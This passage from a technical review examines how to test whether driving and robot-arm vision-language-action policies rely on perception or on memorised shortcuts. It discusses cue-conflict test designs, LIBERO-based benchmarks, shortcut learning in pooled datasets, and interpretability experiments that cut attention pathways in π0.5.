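Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this failure to deceptive appearance. That is convincing for SimLingo's second case, but the scores can't support it in general. A score of zero means the policies failed at the brick wall too. PlanT 2.0 also scored zero, and it receives no images, so no photograph could have misled it. The same policies already had trouble stopping for roads blocked by trucks and hay bales. But TF++ lost only 27 per cent on those roads, so something about the walls made matters worse for this policy. It could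 have been the picture, the flat shape or the unfamiliarity of the object. An evaluator could separate these by putting the same wall in the same place with a photograph, bricks and a plain grey surface in turn, and by also testing a truck as a familiar obstacle.

In the ImageOnObject scenario, a picture of a child or a red traffic light appears on an advertisement or a bus stop. Instead of stopping, the policy should drive on as it does on the paired route without the picture. The picture of the child comes in two sizes. Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate score for this scenario, but they include it in a group of harmless additions. That group had little effect on the scores of the three policies with cameras, so the pictures can't have caused widespread failures.

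A policy that ignored all children would pass this test, so the evaluator needs a third version of the route in which a child-sized figure stands in front of the advertisement and steps out. A good policy should respond much more strongly to the figure than to the printed picture. Some slowing for the picture is tolerable at a distance, where the camera image may not yet contain enough motion to tell the two apart, but this slowing should disappear as the car gets closer. If a policy brakes harder for the larger of the two picture sizes, it is responding to apparent size, since the panel is at the same distance in both cases.

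### Changing the body instead of the scene

All these tests change what the policy sees. Affordances also depend on the body, so an evaluator can keep the scene the same and change the vehicle. The correct action should then shift by an amount the evaluator can calculate in advance.

Experiments on people again provide a template for these tests. In the stair experiment described earlier, the highest step that people judged climbable was a fixed fraction of their leg length. William Warren and Suzanne Whang found that broad-shouldered and narrow-shouldered people both started to turn sideways when a gap was less than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Brett Fajen gave groups of people simulated brakes of different strengths. When they started to brake, the deceleration needed to stop differed between groups, but it was about the same fraction of their own brakes' maximum.

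For a car, the required deceleration is $v^2/2Z$. A policy that starts to brake when this reaches half of the maximum $a_{\max}$ does so at the distance

$$Z = \frac{v^2}{a_{\max}}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at half its maximum needs 50 metres to stop if its brakes can deliver 8 m/s², and 100 metres if they can deliver 4 m/s². If the brakes rather than the tyres limit deceleration, a load that adds 25 per cent to the vehicle's mass cuts deceleration by 20 per cent and lengthens the stopping distance by 25 per cent. A policy that always brakes at a tau of 4 seconds would start at 80 metres in every case, which is early enough for the strong brakes at half their maximum but too late for the weak ones.

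Width is easier to change. The parked-car gap test from the previous section, on which TFv6 and SimLingo differed, could be repeated with a wider car or with a load that sticks out 15 centimetres on each side. A policy that judges the gap relative to the vehicle should refuse gaps up to about 30 centimetres wider than before. One that has learned a fixed width will refuse the same gaps as before and scrape the load against the parked cars in gaps that are now too narrow.

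Such a failure needs careful interpretation, because a policy can only adjust to a change it can detect. Most of the policies in this reference do not receive the car's width or braking strength as input. A person driving a new car doesn't know these either, but learns them within minutes. The evaluator should therefore run the test twice, once without warning and once after the policy has received the new dimensions or practiced with the altered vehicle. Failing without warning shows that the policy is tied to one vehicle, which may be acceptable if the developer never uses it in another. If the policy still fails after practice, its learning does not connect the scene to the vehicle's physical properties.

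The flow-balancing robots that Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe are an early machine version of this test. In simulation, Duchon and colleagues changed the agent's speed without changing its surroundings. The faster the agent moved, the more conservative it became about which gaps it would enter. This makes sense because a faster agent has less time to correct an error between two obstacles. The caution came from the steering equation, without any rule about speed. Duchon and colleagues also varied the field of view. An agent that could see only 60 degrees often got stuck in corners, and one that could see more than 180 degrees kept reacting to obstacles it had already passed.

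### A small test design

The table below lists eight tests based on these conflicts. Each test needs a condition in which the cues agree, to confirm that the policy responds at all, and enough repeated runs to measure how much the policy's behavior ordinarily varies.

Each test is also worth running on simple controllers whose rules the evaluator has written, such as one that brakes at a fixed tau and one that brakes at a fixed growth rate. If the test doesn't distinguish these two, it won't identify which cue a learned policy uses. Simulated evolution can suggest further rules to include. Kadıhasanoğlu, Beer and Bingham (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics techniques used to model information and control*, used it to explore which optical variables and control strategies could solve a driving-like braking task.

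If a policy mixes cues, its response will fall between the two predictions. The evaluator can then report how far the response moved as a fraction of the full predicted change, much as van Dijk and de Croon reported that MonoDepth followed 0.71 of the shift in the horizon.

| Cues in conflict | What changes | What stays constant | Predicted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate and tau | A plain board is 1.8 or 2.5 m wide | Distance, closing speed | Growth rate: brakes earlier for the wide board. Tau: brakes at the same moment. |
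| Apparent size and ground position | The image of a parked car shrinks by half | The point where its wheels meet the road | Size: plans as if the car were twice as far away. Position: same plan. |
| Ground position and image growth | The camera tilts down by one degree | The road, the obstacle, the speed | Position: brakes later. Growth: brakes at the same moment. |
| Distance divided by own speed, and image growth | The vehicle ahead stands still or matches the car's speed | Distance, own speed, lamps off | Distance and own speed: brakes equally for both. Growth: brakes only for the stationary vehicle. |
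| Printed road and solid surface | A wall shows a road, bricks or plain grey | The wall's position and size | Picture: drives on only at the printed road. Surface: stops at all three. |
| Printed child and real movement | A child is printed on a panel or steps out in front of it | Position, apparent size at the start | Picture: brakes equally for both. Movement: brakes hard only for the child who steps out. |
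| Fixed width and width relative to the car | The car's load adds 0.3 m to its width | The gaps between parked cars | Fixed: refuses the same gaps as before. Relative: refuses gaps up to about 0.3 m wider. |
| Fixed time and braking ability | The brakes lose half their strength | Speed, obstacle | Fixed time: starts braking at the same distance. Ability: starts at twice the distance. |

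## Robot arms: moving the object and changing the instruction

A robot arm that picks up a bottle may be reaching for the bottle it sees or for the place where the bottle stood in training. An evaluator can separate these two cues just by moving the bottle, so such tests are easier to run on an arm than on a car.

Most developers of VLAs for robot arms report scores on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023. In LIBERO, an arm with a gripper follows written instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The benchmark's four main suites have ten tasks each. Spatial tasks identify an object by its position, Object tasks vary the object, Goal tasks set different goals in one scene, and Long tasks have several steps.

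The policies are tested on the same 40 tasks that they learn from demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test keeps the instruction, surroundings, objects and condition for success from training, and shifts the starting positions only imperceptibly. In most suites, the scene's appearance, the object's usual place and the instruction therefore all predict the same movement, so a policy can score well by using any one of them.

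### Four changes that separate sight from recall

An evaluator can separate these cues by changing one at a time. The table shows what three simple policies would do. The first finds the named object by sight, the second recognises the scene and repeats the movement that went with it, and the third reaches for the place where the named object usually stood.

| Change | Finds the object by sight | Recalls the scene | Recalls the place |
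|---|---|---|---|
| The object moves, the instruction stays the same | Reaches for the new position | Reaches for the old position | Reaches for the old position |
| The instruction names another object, the scene stays the same | Reaches for the newly named object | Repeats the old task | Reaches for the newly named object's usual place |
| An irrelevant item replaces the target | Does not grasp the item | Grasps the item | Grasps the item |
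| The instruction is blank or scrambled | Has no target and should stop | Repeats the old task | Has no place to look up |

When an evaluator changes only the instruction, the newly named object is still in its usual place, so the robot could find it by sight or from memory. The evaluator can tell which by also moving that object.

The sensible response to a scrambled instruction is to stop, but no demonstration shows an arm not attempting a task, so even a policy that uses its camera well might carry out the usual task. If it does, the instruction had little influence in that scene, but the policy may still have used its camera to find the object.

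### Where the gripper first closes

Success rates are a poor measure for these tests. An arm that reaches for the right object and then drops it is counted as failing, just like one that reaches for an empty spot. An arm can also succeed by repeating a memorised movement if the object has hardly moved. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side of a bottle 5 centimetres wide, so it will still catch the bottle if it has moved one centimetre.

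The place where the gripper first closes is more informative. Suppose the evaluator moves the bottle 12 centimetres to the right. A policy that uses sight closes the gripper about the same distance to the right, while one that relies on recall closes it at the old position. If the gripper closes 3 centimetres to the right, the policy followed a quarter of the shift. The first attempt matters most because, after a miss, a wrist camera may show the bottle and the policy may correct itself.

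### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues tested the open-source policy OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, running each task 50 times. They reported scores above 90 per cent on the standard tasks for all three policies, although another team measured OpenVLA at 76.5 per cent. When they moved the objects or changed the task, success rates fell to or near zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38 per cent of runs on the Goal suite after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Changing an object's colour or size, the wording of the instruction or the background had smaller effects, which varied between policies.

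They also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. If the units are metres, as is usual in such simulators, these are large shifts for a tabletop, and the object may have been in places where no demonstration had placed an object.

The example runs are better evidence of recall than the scores are. When the object had moved, the arm went towards its old position. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. It closed on empty air when nothing was there, and it made nearly the same movement as before when the instruction was "xxx". This is consistent with a policy that recalls the scene, but these are only a few examples. Counting first grasps across all the runs would show how common the behaviour is.

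Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves about how paraphrasing an instruction affects the policies. They describe severe sensitivity in their introduction but apparent stability in their results.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, some of them variants of each other, under seven kinds of change: camera position, the arm's starting pose, the instruction's wording, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. The table gives success rates for five of the policies under four of these changes.

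| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 72.3 |

Six of the ten policies started above 94 per cent. Of those six, three fell below 30 when the camera moved, and only π0 did when the starting pose changed. Fei and colleagues' summary, a fall from 95 per cent to below 30 under "modest" changes, is therefore true of only some policies. The camera changes were also larger than "modest" suggests. The camera moved to as much as twice its original distance, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene.

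The layout category combines two changes that had very different effects. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected several policies, including π0. Moving the target lowered success considerably, which fits the finding in LIBERO-PRO.

Changing the gripper's starting pose can also show whether a policy is replaying a memorized movement, without moving the object. LIBERO policies output changes in the gripper's position, not destinations. If the gripper starts 6 centimetres to the left and the policy repeats its usual movement, the gripper ends 6 centimetres to the left of the object. A policy that uses the gripper's position relative to the object would correct for this. However, an unusual starting pose may also make a policy fail for other reasons.

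The policies do rely on their cameras, since their success fell to nearly zero when black images replaced every camera image. By contrast, the driving policy VAD planned much the same path from blank images. But a policy would need its cameras whether it was recognising a scene or locating an object, so the test with black images doesn't show which of these the policies were doing.

### Camera position and wording are different faults

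Moving the camera doesn't change where the object is, so the arm should make the same movement. A policy may fail this test without relying on recall, because it may find the object correctly in the picture but convert its position into a movement using a rule that holds for only one camera position. MonoDepth, the network that judged distance by height in the image, had a similar weakness. The wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT because it moves with the gripper, so its view of the gripper stays the same wherever the outside camera is.

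A robot policy can correctly make the same movement for differently worded instructions, such as "put the soup in the basket" and "the soup belongs in the basket." Making the same movement is a fault only when the instruction's meaning changes. A test made only of paraphrases can't detect this fault, because a policy that ignores the instruction gets a perfect score for stability.

Fei and colleagues therefore also changed the meaning of the instruction. With both objects on the table, they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", and the success rate fell nearly to zero. The arms usually carried out the original task. One policy that was supposed to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup instead.

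Rewording the instructions alone lowered π0's score by 33 points and OpenVLA's by 50. A policy that ignored the instructions would have lost nothing, so the abstract's conclusion that the policies tend to ignore them completely is too strong.

### Policies trained without instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without instructions to see how much of each benchmark it could still solve, just as driving researchers trained policies without cameras. They trained it on all four LIBERO suites together.

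| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can tell from the picture what to do. In Goal, ten tasks share the same objects in the same places, so the score of 9.8 per cent is about what a policy would get by picking a task at random (10 per cent).

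Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is how much information the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains after seeing the image. If each scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the instruction can't add anything to the prediction of the action. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, the right side is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. The inequality describes the training data, not the policy. When each scene has one task, a policy can fit the data without using the instruction, but it may still use it.

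They found a similar result on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, where the policy succeeded in 44.6 per cent of runs without instructions and 47.8 per cent with them. Their evidence from more varied data is weaker. On two large sets of real robot recordings, training without instructions gave an error of 0.13. They call this comparable to the 0.08 with instructions, but it is about 60 per cent higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator with unfamiliar scenes, the policy without instructions scored nearly zero, while a standard policy from the same framework scored 55.2 per cent. So the standard policy seems to have learned to use its instructions from those recordings.

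In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and reported a significant drop in performance only on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the Goal score. Without an instruction, no policy should be able to tell which of the ten Goal tasks to perform.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

The Goal score of 97.4 per cent shows that policies can learn to use an instruction when the data require it. But a policy could treat each instruction as a label for one of ten memorised movements. Hou and Zhao (2026) tested for this in *LangGap* by writing new tasks that kept a familiar starting scene identical but changed which object to move, where to put it, which of two similar objects the instruction described, or whether to use a drawer. They checked in the simulator that every new task was physically possible.

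They ran π0.5 20 times on each of the 40 original tasks and 59 new ones. Its success rate fell from 93.8 to 21.4 per cent:

| Change to the instruction | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Another object | 38 | 29.3% |
| Another destination | 13 | 0.0% |
| Another description of position | 5 | 11.0% |
| Another drawer action | 3 | 31.7% |

The arm never took an object to a new destination in 260 attempts. Its success rate with new objects ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the task, so the instructions did affect what π0.5 did in some tasks. Hou and Zhao suggest that it succeeded when the new instruction resembled one from training.

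A success rate also doesn't fully show why an arm failed. The arm could interpret "put the bowl on the stove" correctly and still fail because it never learned that movement from that position. Recording whether it took the bowl to the old destination would distinguish a language error from a movement error.

Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 further on some of the new tasks. Training on one new task raised success on it from 3.75 to 90 per cent, which they attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks and one original, success on the new tasks reached 28 per cent, but adding the other original tasks reduced this to 4 per cent. With sixteen new tasks from three suites, success on the new tasks fell from 26.2 to 6.2 per cent. They interpret this pattern as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs. But they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, on a single consumer graphics card, and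 ran each of the sixteen tasks five times. Larger-scale training might give a different result.

### How pooled data create shortcuts

LIBERO is small, but training on much more data often fails to produce better policies. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined why, using Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many separate collections. The camera, table and tasks vary little within each collection but differ a great deal between collections. In one demonstration, three policies trained on the pool were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another collection.

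The problem can arise even if each dataset is sound on its own. Suppose one laboratory films an arm picking up cups, with the camera on the left, and another films an arm picking up blocks, with the camera on the right. Neither the camera position nor the task varies within a laboratory, so the position carries no information about the task. Once the datasets are pooled, the camera position identifies the task perfectly, so a policy can ignore both the instruction and the object.

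Xing and colleagues measure this link on a scale from 0, where the view reveals nothing about the task, to 1, where each determines the other. For two equally large collections that share no views and no tasks, it is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of views and tasks within both collections, in bits. With one view and one task in each, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and the link is one third.

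Variety within the collections weakens the link between view and task relative to everything else that varies, but does not remove it, because the view can still be used to identify which laboratory made the recording, and so which four tasks are possible. Overlap removes the link if both laboratories use the same four views equally often, because the view then gives no information about the task.

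One experiment in LIBERO paired one range of camera views with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairs. Three policies, including a pretrained π0, relied on the view when each range was narrow and the two were far apart. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced this reliance. But more variety can also do harm when each task has its own view. Increasing the number of such views from 2 to 10 cut one policy's success on the swapped pairs to zero, because the policy could again identify the task from the view.

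The researchers repeated the test on a real arm with two cameras. They trained π0 on one object seen from the first camera and a different object seen from the second, then swapped the cameras. The "shortcut degree" is the extent to which the policy did the task paired with the camera in training instead of the task in the instruction.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success after the swap |
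|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The result with the third object is more interesting, because the added recordings never showed the first two objects from the swapped cameras. They only showed that the camera position doesn't determine the task. This is encouraging evidence for a low-effort remedy, though it comes from one arm and a few objects, and the added recordings also gave the policy more training data.

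### Remedies as of late 2026

Several teams have since tried to fix these faults, either by training on more varied data or by changing what the policy learns to represent. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Layout | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same, trained further on altered scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
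| DILL | 68.4 | 21.4 | 2.9 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| JAM with a vision-language model | 80.8 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| JAM with a video generator | 25.4 | 68.0 | 92.6 | 81.4 | 64.5 |

Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording and noise, and with extra objects on the table. DILL comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. It works in two stages:

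1. One encoder learns to give the same code to a clip and to an altered version of it, for instance with another view or background. A second encoder learns to give the same code to different clips altered in the same way. Training also pushes the two codes to be independent.
2. The policy learns to predict the first encoder's code for the next moments of the task, while training discourages its representation of the present from carrying the information in the second code. It chooses its actions from the prediction and that representation.

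Using only an outside camera, DILL averaged a 69.1 per cent success rate across changes of camera, lighting, background and noise, compared with 57.7 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera. But DILL did no better than older policies when the arm's starting pose changed, and it succeeded in only 2.9 per cent of runs with reworded instructions. DILL seems to depend on the exact wording used in training. This differs from the indifference to language that Fei and colleagues described, because a policy that ignored its instructions would have lost little from a rewording.

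DILL's results with swapped cameras are better. Kim and colleagues repeated the LIBERO test in which each group of tasks has its own range of views. After the swap, a standard policy never completed the right task, and in 73 per cent of cases it did the task that had gone with the view in training. DILL completed the right task in 58 per cent of cases and took this shortcut in 5 per cent. On a real arm, where the target's colour went with the camera position in training, DILL raised success after the swap from 29.7 to 80.2 per cent. A variant that learned from the present code instead of the future one reached 83.3 per cent, so predicting the future was not needed to remove the shortcut there.

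*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes JAM, which adds a different training task. The policy's image features must also predict an encoding of what the cameras will show a moment later. The part of the network that makes this prediction is discarded after training. Built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-2B, JAM scored 81.1 per cent, but the same policy without the extra training task scored 77.0. Much of JAM's advantage over older policies must therefore come from something else, such as the underlying model. Yu and colleagues used a fixed subset of 1,506 tasks, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

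JAM's scores of 61.4 and 68.0 per cent for changed starting poses are much higher than π0's 6.6. They are also better evidence that JAM uses what it sees than a good camera score, because the arm has to move differently from each new pose. The score of 92.6 for wording is less informative, because LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions without changing the task, and outside the Goal suite a policy can usually infer the task from the scene.

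### Perception or wider recall

Training on altered scenes can raise a policy's score without teaching it to locate objects. Fei and colleagues made their extra recordings by replaying the original LIBERO movements in the altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded, so the movement for each task stayed the same while the pictures changed. A policy could learn from these recordings to repeat a memorized movement in response to more pictures.

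The results fit this explanation. Success rose by 37 points with altered cameras, where the old movement is still correct, but by less than 9 points with altered starting poses, where the arm needs a new movement. The training data contained no altered starting poses or displaced targets, because the researchers could not reliably generate movements for moved objects. The training cameras also differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the camera score doesn't show how well the policy would handle an unfamiliar view.

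Training on more varied pictures also did little to stop a policy from relying on a shortcut in the data. When Kim and colleagues trained a standard policy on the same augmented recordings that DILL used, it completed the right task in only 2 per cent of runs with swapped views. DILL did better because it separates task from appearance. But people have to decide in advance which changes are irrelevant, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DILL doesn't cover biases in starting states or object layouts.

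The swapped-camera tests show whether the policy chooses the right task, but not whether it uses the camera image to locate the object. If each object stands in its usual place, a policy could pass the tests by matching the instruction to a memorised movement and ignoring the camera. π0's success with the third object and DILL's success on the real arm are good evidence that they stopped using the camera position as a cue, but weaker evidence that they use the image to locate objects.

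To test that, an evaluator could train a policy with the object at 0, 10 and 20 centimetres along a line, then place the object at 5, 15 and 30 centimetres and record where the gripper first closes. A policy that has only memorised more positions will close at one of the three trained positions. One that has learned to locate the object will close at 5 and 15 centimetres, and perhaps at 30. If it succeeds at 5 and 15 but not at 30, it has learned to use sight within its training range, which may be enough for an arm that always works at the same table.

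## Evidence from inside the network

When a robot's gripper closes where a bottle used to stand, the movement alone doesn't show why. The policy may have failed to detect the bottle in the image, or it may have detected it but still followed another cue to the old position. In the first case the policy must learn to detect the bottle, and in the second it must learn to give that information more weight. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining signals inside the network.

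### Attention maps, probes and interventions

Most current policies are transformers, networks that process their input as tokens. One token may stand for a patch of the camera image, another for a word of the instruction and another for part of the coming movement. In each layer, a token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens. If token $j$ offers the information $v_j$ and token $i$ gives it the weight $w_{ij}$, then token $i$ receives

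$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

These weights are the network's attention, and an attention map displays them over the image. A saliency map looks similar but marks the pixels that matter most to the output by some measure. For example, it may mark the smallest set of pixels from which a depth network can still produce its result.

Attention maps are the weakest kind of internal evidence. A large weight on the image patch showing a pedestrian shows that the model took information from that patch, but not what information it took or whether it affected the action. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of two robot policies on LIBERO's Long tasks. OpenVLA's most heavily weighted patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for π0.5. Yet OpenVLA succeeded in 58 per cent of runs, compared with 93.5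 per cent for π0.5.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. If it does well on new scenes, the activity encodes the fact, but the policy may still not use it. Suppose the lamp follower from the worked example contains two internal numbers. One, $h_1$, is the closing speed in metres per second, and the other, $h_2$, is 1 when the lamps ahead are lit and 0 when they are not. The policy brakes at

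$$a = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2.5\,h_2.$$

A probe can recover the closing speed perfectly from $h_1$, but the policy multiplies $h_1$ by zero, so raising it from 0 to 10 doesn't change the braking. Switching $h_2$ from 1 to 0 stops the braking. Real policies can behave similarly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which the target's identity could still be decoded when the arm reached for another object.

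A probe can also appear to find a fact that the network doesn't encode. In ordinary traffic, the lamps are usually lit when the gap is closing, so a probe could predict a closing gap fairly well from $h_2$ alone. An evaluator should test the probe on scenes where the lamps are lit but the gap isn't closing, and on scenes where the gap is closing but the lamps are off.

Interventions give stronger evidence because researchers change an internal signal and measure the effect on the action, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$ above. Removing a signal shows whether the action depended on it in that scene, and replacing it can also show what it contained. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Swann and colleagues inserted π0.5's image tokens from a run with a different instruction into the current run, which could redirect the arm to the other run's target.

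### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they followed LIBERO-PRO and swapped the target with another object while keeping the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene but requested a different object, which was not in its usual training location. Where the gripper first closes shows whether a policy goes to the original task's location, memorized with the scene (a scene shortcut), goes to the location memorized for the requested object (an instruction shortcut), or finds the object by sight.

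The table gives the percentage of first closes at each place, out of 100 or 200 runs per test.

| Policy | Target moved: old place | Target moved: target | New request: scene's original place | New request: object's training place | New request: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
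| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

Only the new request distinguishes the two shortcuts. The instruction had little or no effect on where OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA reached. It did redirect the three π policies, but nearly always to a remembered place. An evaluator who only checked whether the arm responded to a new instruction would have passed the π policies.

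Only π0.5 reached the moved target, in 42 of 200 runs. To find out why, the researchers measured the attention from the words naming an object to the image patches showing it. In π0.5, this attention followed objects to their new positions. Attention to an object there averaged 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named it, and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other policies they measured, attention to the named object was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the image average.

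All three π policies are built on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention also follows a moved object. π0 and π0-FAST seem to have lost this ability during their general robot training, since they already lacked it before any training on LIBERO.

π0.5's attention follows the moved object, but its arm usually goes to the object's old location. The attention could have no effect on the movement, or its effect could be outweighed by a stronger influence.

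### Cutting two pathways

The instruction can affect π0.5's movement through two pathways. In the visual pathway, image tokens take in information from the instruction, which can mark the patches showing the named object, and the action tokens then use information from those patches. In the direct pathway, the action tokens use information directly from the instruction tokens.

Zhang and colleagues cut each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction. They checked that each cut worked as intended. With the visual pathway cut, for example, rearranging the instruction's words no longer changed the image tokens.

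The researchers ran each condition 200 times with moved targets, 40 times for each of the five tasks. In two tasks, the target's new position had been used for targets in other tasks during training, so the arm might have reached it by a shortcut. The researchers didn't count reaches in those two tasks as correct, but the success column includes all five tasks.

| Pathway cut | Correct reaches | First closes at the old place | Successful runs |
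|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Visual | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the visual pathway eliminated all 29 of π0.5's correct reaches, so those reaches depended on it. Cutting only the direct pathway raised the number to 64, so that pathway had been preventing some correct reaches. Only three tasks could count, and the increase was from 24 to 53 per cent of their 120 runs. Cutting both pathways left only 4 correct reaches, so the extra reaches also depended on the visual pathway. π0.5 therefore uses information about where the object is, but the direct effect of the instruction often overrides it.

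The increase to 64 is more convincing than the fall to zero. Cutting connections can make a network fail for many reasons, but random damage is unlikely to send an arm to the right object more often.

A replacement experiment supports the same explanation. In the orange juice task, the researchers gave the image tokens the normal instruction but gave the action tokens an instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 runs, the gripper then first closed where the second object had been during training. It never did so when the action tokens received the normal instruction or none. The direct pathway can therefore carry the memory of a particular place.

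However, the direct pathway doesn't explain every return to the old place. The gripper still closed there in 86 runs with both pathways cut, when the instruction could not affect the movement. The image alone must have caused this, so π0.5 also has something like a scene shortcut. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their cuts don't fully separate the useful visual information from the shortcuts.

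The experiment also showed that attention maps can fail to show an improvement in behavior. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the correct reaches, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object barely changed.

In π0, by contrast, neither cut on its own produced a correct reach in 200 runs, which fits the finding that π0's attention doesn't follow moved objects. Both policies usually make the same mistake, but π0.5 has useful information about the target's position that π0 seems to lack.

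### Strengthening the visual signal

If this explanation is right, strengthening the visual pathway and weakening the direct one should improve π0.5 without further training. Zhang and colleagues developed a method to do this, Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps, each time in a direction $v$ that the network calculates. At every step, the method recalculates this direction with each pathway cut in turn. The differences show what each pathway contributed:

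$$v_g = v - v_{\text{visual cut}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct cut}}.$$

It then moves in the direction

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

In this invented example, positive numbers mean movement towards the target's new position and negative numbers mean movement towards its old one. Suppose $v$ is −1.0, and would be −1.2 without the visual pathway and −0.1 without the direct one, so the visual pathway contributes +0.2 and the direct pathway −0.9. Removing the direct contribution leaves −0.1, so the arm still moves slightly the wrong way. Adding five times the visual contribution to that gives +0.9, so the arm goes to the new position.

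On the Object suite with moved targets, the method raised correct reaches from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent of 500 runs, and success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. These figures cover all ten tasks, including those where the target's position was familiar from other tasks. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The researchers had chosen the method's settings using some of the same tasks and starting positions. On runs with different tasks and different starting positions from those, correct reaches still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent.

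The gain varied greatly between objects. With the method, the arm reached the orange juice in every run, up from 28 per cent, but it never reached the barbecue sauce with or without the method. π0.5's attention didn't single out the sauce when the instruction named it, so there was little for the method to strengthen. π0's attention didn't single out the named target either, and it reached the target in only 6 of 500 runs with the method and in none without it. These failures support the explanation, because the method helped where the researchers had found a usable visual signal. The method also helped little in a separate test with targets more than 30 centimetres from their training positions, where it raised correct reaches from 0 to 17 in 246 runs.

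An older method, CAG, strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. When the target was the alphabet soup, CAG cut correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50 runs. The gripper usually closed first on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Making a policy respond more strongly to language can therefore make an instruction shortcut worse.

### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

Shi and colleagues made similar cuts in the original LIBERO scenes, where each target is in its usual place. The table shows π0.5's success rates over 200 runs per suite.

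| Connections blocked | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| From text to action | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| From images to action | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between images and text, and from text to action | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

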